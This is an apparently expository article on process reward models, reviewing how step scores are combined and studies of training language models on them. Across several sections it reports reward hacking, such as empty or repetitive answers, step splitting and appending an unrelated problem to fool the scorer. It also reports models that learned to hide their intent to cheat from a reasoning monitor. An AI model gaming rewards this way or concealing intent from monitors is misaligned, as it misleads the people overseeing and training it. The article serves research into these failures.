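An agent that maximizes the sum of action values takes route 2 and gets 2/3 instead of 1. The first step's action value already includes a forecast of the finish, so the sum counts the finish twice. The promise scores that process reward models learn from rollouts are also action values. Jia and colleagues call it theoretically incorrect to use them in place of rewards when training language models. Their objection applies to adding up the scores, not to ranking finished solutions by the last score.

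### When every step must succeed

These results assume that a plan's value is a sum. If a plan succeeds only when every step does, outcomes can be far less informative. A lock with 20 two-way dials is an example. It has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and only one opens it. The number of tries needed to find that combination depends on what each try reveals:

| What a try reveals | Tries needed at most |
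|---|---|
| Which dials are right | 1 |
| How many dials are right | 20 |
| Whether the lock opens | 1,048,575 |

Someone who is told how many dials on a combination lock are right can turn one dial at a time and see whether the number rises or falls, but if they are told only that the lock stayed shut, they can rule out just one combination.

Ren and Xie prove that no learner can avoid this cost for goals of this kind. After n trajectories, the learner's chance of success can still fall short of the best possible by

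¼ × (1 − n/2^(H−1))

on average. For 20 dials, it takes at least 262,144 trajectories to guarantee a shortfall of no more than 1/8. Poor coverage is not the reason, because random tries include each setting of each dial half of the time. Taking logarithms, which usually turns a product into a sum, does not help either, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

We could make the goal a sum by recording all earlier dial settings in the state and giving a single reward at the end. The theorem for sums then applies, but the winning last step, with the right history, appears in the data only about once in a million tries. C is then about a million, so the guarantee is useless at realistic sample sizes. Advantages remain valid but become hard to measure. If μ turns the dials at random, setting the last dial correctly after 19 correct ones has an advantage of 1/2, but setting the first dial correctly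 has an advantage of about one in a million.

Ren and Xie also give conditions under which outcome labels are enough for rules other than the sum. The rule must have the form that backward calculation under uncertainty requires, a·v + b, where v is the value of everything later. The factor a must lie between 0 and 1, a and b must not change too sharply with the current step's score, and for any value the learner might assign to a step, some step score must produce it.

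The amount of data then depends on two coefficients. One measures how much outcomes hide differences between step scores, and the other measures how much a single stage of backward calculation hides them. The lock has the form a·v + b, but changing the correct setting of one dial changes the outcome for only 2 of the 1,048,576 combinations, even though it changes that dial's score in every try. The first coefficient is therefore at least 524,288, and the data requirement in the bound grows in proportion to it.

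These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When the goal is a sum, moving value from one step to another leaves every total unchanged, so the first coefficient can be infinite even though sums are learnable. Ren and Xie acknowledge that they have not fully characterized which goals are learnable.

### Why other studies favour step labels

Several other studies find a larger advantage for step labels, usually because they ask the learner to do something different. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) examines how well outcomes can show whether an early step was valid. Each later step blurs the difference that the early step made. If at most a fraction η of the statistical difference survives each step, at most ηᵏ survives k steps, and the number of outcomes needed grows at least as fast as 1/ηᵏ. In one of the paper's examples, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about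 109 steps from the end when η = 0.9, but only 32 when η = 0.7. If the plan is also checked partway through, the distance for earlier steps is measured to the next check instead of to the end. With η = 0.7, three evenly spaced checks would bring every step of a 100-step plan within 32 steps of a check or the end.

Emadi attributes the difference from Jia and colleagues' result to coverage, because C grows exponentially with length in this setting. The two papers also have different aims. If η = 0.7 and 50 steps remain, taking a valid step instead of an invalid one changes the plan's chance of success by at most about 0.002 percentage points, given the same initial difference as in the example. Someone ranking plans by their results can ignore such a step, but someone looking for the false line in a proof cannot. Emadi's limit applies to tests that use only outcomes. A learner that sees recurring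 intermediate states can first find out which late states lead to success, and then which early steps lead to those states.

Guo's thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), compares step labels with final-answer labels for training a verifier, which judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. It derives that, for a chain of n steps, final-answer labels require about n/ln n times as many examples as step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the predicted ratio was 5.4 and the observed ratio was 4.8. Step labels have this advantage only if different ways of reasoning can produce the same distribution of final answers, because the step labels then contain information that the answers lack. Guo notes that the result is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which allows differences that grow with a power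 of the plan's length. The predicted ratio is more useful than the underlying bounds, which Guo admits are too loose to predict how many examples a real model needs.

Jia and colleagues assume a fixed set of trajectories that already covers the relevant actions. An agent that learns by exploring has to find those actions itself, and *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a fundamental gap between outcome and step feedback in that setting.

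### Step checking that develops from outcome training

Training on outcomes can also assign credit to steps without anyone designing it to. GRPO, a common method for training language models, samples a group of answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one of four answers is correct, so the average score is 0.25, and the correct answer begins with the same lines as one wrong answer. The shared lines receive a push of 0.75 from the correct answer and −0.25 from the wrong one, or 0.5 in total. They would get the same total if each of these two answers gave them a step reward of 0.5, the success rate of the two answers, and GRPO subtracted the group's average of 0.25 each time.

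Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that a common version of GRPO, which makes one update per batch, is equivalent to training with a process reward model. Answers that share a beginning act as rollouts from it. If answers share no beginning, each step receives the outcome reward.

Another approach is to assume a model of how errors spread. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tracks the probability that the reasoning is still sound after each step, where a step can introduce an error or repair one. The final probability depends on every step, so an outcome label trains the predictions for all of them. But if steps can't repair errors, a 50 percent chance of an error lowers the final probability equally at the first step or the last, so the outcome label can't distinguish the two cases. The method can also train on labelled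 steps, which help to locate the error.

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to label the steps of a solution accurately by rewarding only its verdict on the whole solution. The model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then judges whether the solution is correct. They tested it on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. After training on 3,200 solutions, the score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100.

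The written reasoning was essential. In a separate test with a related model, training improved the score by 13.9 points when the model reasoned first, but by only 0.7 when it gave the labels directly. Fan and colleagues explain the result with a lower bound on how much the reasoning reveals about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step's correctness is known

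The bound is positive when the outcome is hard to guess, the verdicts are accurate and the steps largely determine the outcome. But a right-or-wrong outcome contains at most one bit of information, while locating an error that is equally likely to be in any of ten steps takes more than three bits. The bound alone therefore cannot explain the high score. The model had probably learned much about checking mathematics already, and the outcome labels mainly trained it to use that knowledge. In Jia and colleagues' bound, this prior knowledge makes N smaller because it leaves fewer candidates to choose between.

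The method works less well when these conditions fail. On tasks for AI agents, average accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. Fan and colleagues attribute the small gain to failures caused by missing actions or fruitless searches rather than by a clearly wrong step. One weaker model kept getting better at judging outcomes while its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined, which suggests it had learned a shortcut. Better error-finding also did little to improve choices between whole solutions. When the 4-billion-parameter model chose among eight answers to each problem, training raised its accuracy only from 72.8 to 73.3 percent.

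## What happens when a model is trained on combined step scores?

Best-of-N selection only chooses among answers that a model would have written anyway, but training changes what the model writes, so flaws in the step scores and in the rule that combines them matter much more. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that gets a high score without solving the problem. With eight answers per question, the trick appears on about 0.08 percent of questions. In a training run with 512 answers per update and 500 updates, it would appear about 26 times at the same rate, and the rate will rise because each high score makes the trick more likely. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the reward goes up while the model gets worse at the task.

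Reward hacking can have two causes. The step scores may be wrong, for example if a scorer gives 0.9 to a false step, or the scores may be right but the rule for combining them wrong. If the rule is to add the scores, a solution that correctly works out 2 + 2 twenty times gets a high total without solving the problem. We can tell the causes apart by asking whether perfectly accurate step scores would remove the failure.

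### Training on the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed that researchers often pick finished solutions by their lowest step score but train models on the sum. Their method, PURE, trains on the lowest score too. Its aim is to maximize the expected value of

min(r₁, …, rₙ),

where r₁ to rₙ are the scores of a solution's steps. Standard training software gives each step a return, which is its own score plus all later ones. PURE keeps that software and changes the scores first:

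r*ᵢ = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)]

The factors that multiply the scores add up to 1, and the lowest score gets the largest factor. As T approaches 0, the lowest score's factor approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so the sum of the new scores approaches the lowest original score. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1, the best of three values they tried.

Take a solution with two good planning steps, a false calculation and a final line:

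| Step | Score | Return under the sum | Return under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the approach | 0.9 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Choose a formula | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Miscalculate | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| State the answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Training makes steps with high returns more likely. When the return is a sum of step scores, training encourages planning and discourages calculating, so a model can learn to plan and never calculate. In one of the paper's examples, a response describes seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression but never puts in a number. Under PURE, which uses the minimum score instead, training discourages every step up to the mistake. The sum also has no upper limit, since twenty planning steps at 0.9 add up to 18, whereas the minimum can't exceed the highest step score.

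Cheng and colleagues first trained a scorer on human judgments of whether each step is correct. They then trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems with three kinds of reward: step scores combined by PURE, a check of the final answer, or both. For training with both, the correct answers were supplied for only about 800 of the problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests.

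| Base model | Before training | Step scores | Answer check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | **47.6** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | **53.3** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | **43.3** |

Summing the step scores instead made training collapse at update 25. By update 80, the second model's average accuracy had fallen to about 30 percent, well below where it started, and adding answer checks to the sum did not prevent this. Training with PURE stayed stable for more than 200 updates. Runs that used step scores needed about 30 percent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500 as runs that used answer checks alone. When the same kinds of scores are used only to pick a finished answer, the choice of rule for combining them usually changes accuracy by a point or two.

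The case against the sum is strong, but the 53.3 percent average should be read with some caution. Its lead over the single rewards comes mostly from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where the model trained on the combined reward scored 82.5 percent and the models trained on single rewards each scored 60.0. Averaged over the other four tests, the three models are within a point of each other. The 49.3 for step scores also seems to be an error, because the five test scores average 48.3. All these figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they leave out any later decline.

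### Empty answers and repetition

Later, at update 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to give far fewer right answers while its combined step score kept rising. It had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Every run that relied only on step scores eventually showed reward hacking.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to the scorer, which processes steps in order and scores each one without information about whether more follow. Using the minimum step score also contributes, because removing a step can never lower it. "Thank you." with a score of 0.9 therefore ranks above a complete proof whose weakest line scores 0.8. Even a perfect judge of correctness could give "Thank you." a high score because it contains no mistake, but a scorer that accurately estimated the chance of reaching the right answer would not. In practice, checking the final answer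 on a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable.

Answer checks can fail as well. In another run, which used both rewards but doubled the step scores, the model first produced long, repetitive responses that the checker accepted as correct at update 361, and training collapsed by update 365. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such responses a reward of 0, but this hardly helped, because the model began to repeat itself in near-synonyms that their repetition detector missed.

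### Splitting and merging steps

The mean seems to avoid the sum's preference for long solutions. But when the model decides where one step ends and the next begins, it can change the mean without changing the solution. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a model with the reward

0.4 · (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 · verdict,

where the verdict is 1 if the scorer accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise. The model began to split simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270, with separate steps for parts of an addition.

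If only one step is wrong, lengthening an answer from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 94.7 to 97.4 percent and the reward by only about 0.011. This small increase matters because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers. When all the answers to a problem get the same verdict, tiny differences in the share of correct steps determine the whole update. Rahman and colleagues compared four rewards, and this one gave the lowest accuracy.

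Another of their rewards had the opposite effect, and the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step. Each correct step in a solution of K steps scored 1/K, and each wrong one scored −1/K. The method subtracted the group's average step reward from each step's reward, then added up the results. If most solutions have ten correct steps, the average is about 0.1. A correct ten-step solution then gets 10 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0, while a correct one-step solution gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

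Cheng and colleagues ran into the same problem when they subtracted an average for each step. Their software treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the model stopped leaving blank lines. They solved the problem by subtracting an average for each token (the short piece of text a language model writes at a time) and calculating that average over a fixed maximum length. In both cases, the subtraction moved the zero point of the step scores, which changes the ranking of plans that differ in length.

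*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (September 2026) supports using the minimum over the mean outside mathematics. It compares the two rules on multiple-choice medical questions with all other settings equal. Under the mean, the reward approached its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy fell to 0.9 points below that of the untrained model. Accuracy improved under the minimum, which, unlike the mean, doesn't let many easy steps make up for a bad one.

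Rahman and colleagues got good results without combining step scores by any formula. Their best scorer explains and judges each step in writing, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Training on that verdict alone produced an average accuracy of 47.4 percent on six tests, compared with 43.9 percent for training on known answers. At first, however, the model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the scorer judged that problem instead. Test accuracy fell almost to zero. They fixed this by allowing only one final answer per response, with nothing after it.

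### Changing the scores and the rule together

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) show in *Linking Process to Outcome* that correcting only the scores or only the rule for combining them may not be enough. When they trained models on sums of conventional step scores, the reward rose quickly, but the responses became repetitive and accuracy fell. In one case, the model stopped solving an arithmetic sequence problem and wrote "Let's solve the first 9 terms" over and over.

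Their alternative, *conditional reward modeling*, estimates the probability h that each step makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step did. The step's reward is log(1 − h). Adding these rewards ranks solutions by the product of their 1 − h values, which is the chance that the whole solution is still right. A harmless repetition has h = 0 and a reward of 0, so padding a solution with repetitions does not raise its total.

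They also tested the scores and the logarithm separately. The table shows the average accuracy in percent over their six mathematics tests, all with Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| | Adding the scores | Adding their logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional step scores | 36.9 | 35.3 |
| Conditional step scores | 36.8 | **48.5** |

The top row uses the usual estimate of whether a step is correct as the score, and the bottom row uses 1 − h. Changing only the score or only the rule for combining scores did not help. PURE averaged 42.2 in the same comparison, also without answer checks. More than half of the advantage over conventional scores comes from two sets of 30 problems each, so its size is uncertain, but the pattern supports choosing a rule that fits what the scores measure.

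Adding the conditional scores without logarithms should favour long answers, since each extra step can only increase the total, but the model's answers became very short. We can work out from a scoring rule which answers score best, but not always which ones a model will find during training.

Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, with the logarithm of the chance of success as the potential. Such shaping normally can't change which solution ranks first, but this guarantee requires the final potential to be fixed at zero. Here training maximizes the final potential, so errors in the scorer can change the ranking.

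### Wrong scores under any rule

A better rule for combining step scores can't help if training doesn't combine them. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A scorer estimated how likely each action was to lead to success. The model proposed different actions for the same situation and learned to prefer higher-scoring ones, so training never added or averaged scores across steps.

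The agent's success rate started falling after 400 updates, dropping from 82 to 70 percent while the step reward kept rising. The scorer had learned from 10,000 runs of an earlier version of the agent, and the new version was reaching situations that those runs did not cover well. Choudhury trained several scorers on different parts of the data to see whether disagreement between them would reveal the problem, but all their scores kept rising. Retraining the scorer on the newer agent's runs worked better, and over three rounds of retraining, success on new tasks rose from 64.9 to 88.1 percent.

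A second scorer can sometimes expose the fault. In *VeriGate*, a model trained on the product of step scores wrote answers that averaged 0.51 on the scorer used in training but 0.03 on another, and under 2 percent of the answers were right. If the product rule had been the only problem, both scorers should have rated the answers highly. The model had instead learned patterns that raised only the first scorer's ratings.

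Scoring written reasoning carries a further risk, because a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalized a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Someone who read only the written steps would have thought the penalty was working. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against strong optimization pressure on written reasoning.

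### Step scores in current training

Published methods for training models to reason usually base the main reward on checks of the final answer. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. Recent methods mostly use step scores to support answer checks, but differ in when those scores count.

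VeriGate uses step scores only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, because all its answers get the same reward. This is common on hard problems: before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed in this way on 45.6 percent of the problems in the MATH training set. The results for that model on MATH-500 show how much the restriction matters:

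| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer checks only | 39.8 |
| Product of step scores, always | 14.2 |
| Product, only when all answers fail | 39.6 |
| VeriGate's step rewards, always | 34.0 |
| VeriGate's step rewards, only when all answers fail | **41.6** |

Restricting the product to failed groups raised accuracy by 25 points, while replacing the restricted product with VeriGate's own rule added only 2 more. That rule gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones, then compares the sum with the average for the problem. The paper proves that adding the same amount to all these sums changes nothing. But adding the same amount to every step score does matter, because a step's sum grows more when more steps follow it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy hardly varied with the reward used. It was 61.7 percent for answer checks, 61.0 for the product and 62.3 for VeriGate.

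Another option is to use step scores early and then phase them out. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (October 2026) trains an agent to edit videos. When the step reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on gathering evidence with its tools and often stopped before producing a final result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone. This gain was small, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the harm caused by a fixed weight.

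The same problem arises when engineers add up scores for several qualities of a whole answer instead of scores for its steps. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) describes an agent whose reward was a weighted sum of correctness and four other qualities, such as low cost and valid actions. Around update 1302, accuracy began to fall while the total reward kept rising, because the agent could earn the easier points without being correct. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such failures to combining the rewards into a single number. If two answers have the same weighted total, training treats them as equally good, even if one is correct and the other is wrong but costs less.

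The experiments that compared rules for combining step scores used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and mostly mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. They are good evidence that a rule can work for selection but fail in training. They are weaker evidence about the largest models, which may exploit the scores in different ways, and about tasks where nobody can check the final result. Errors in the scores and the rule matter most on those tasks, because there are no answer checks to correct the step scores.
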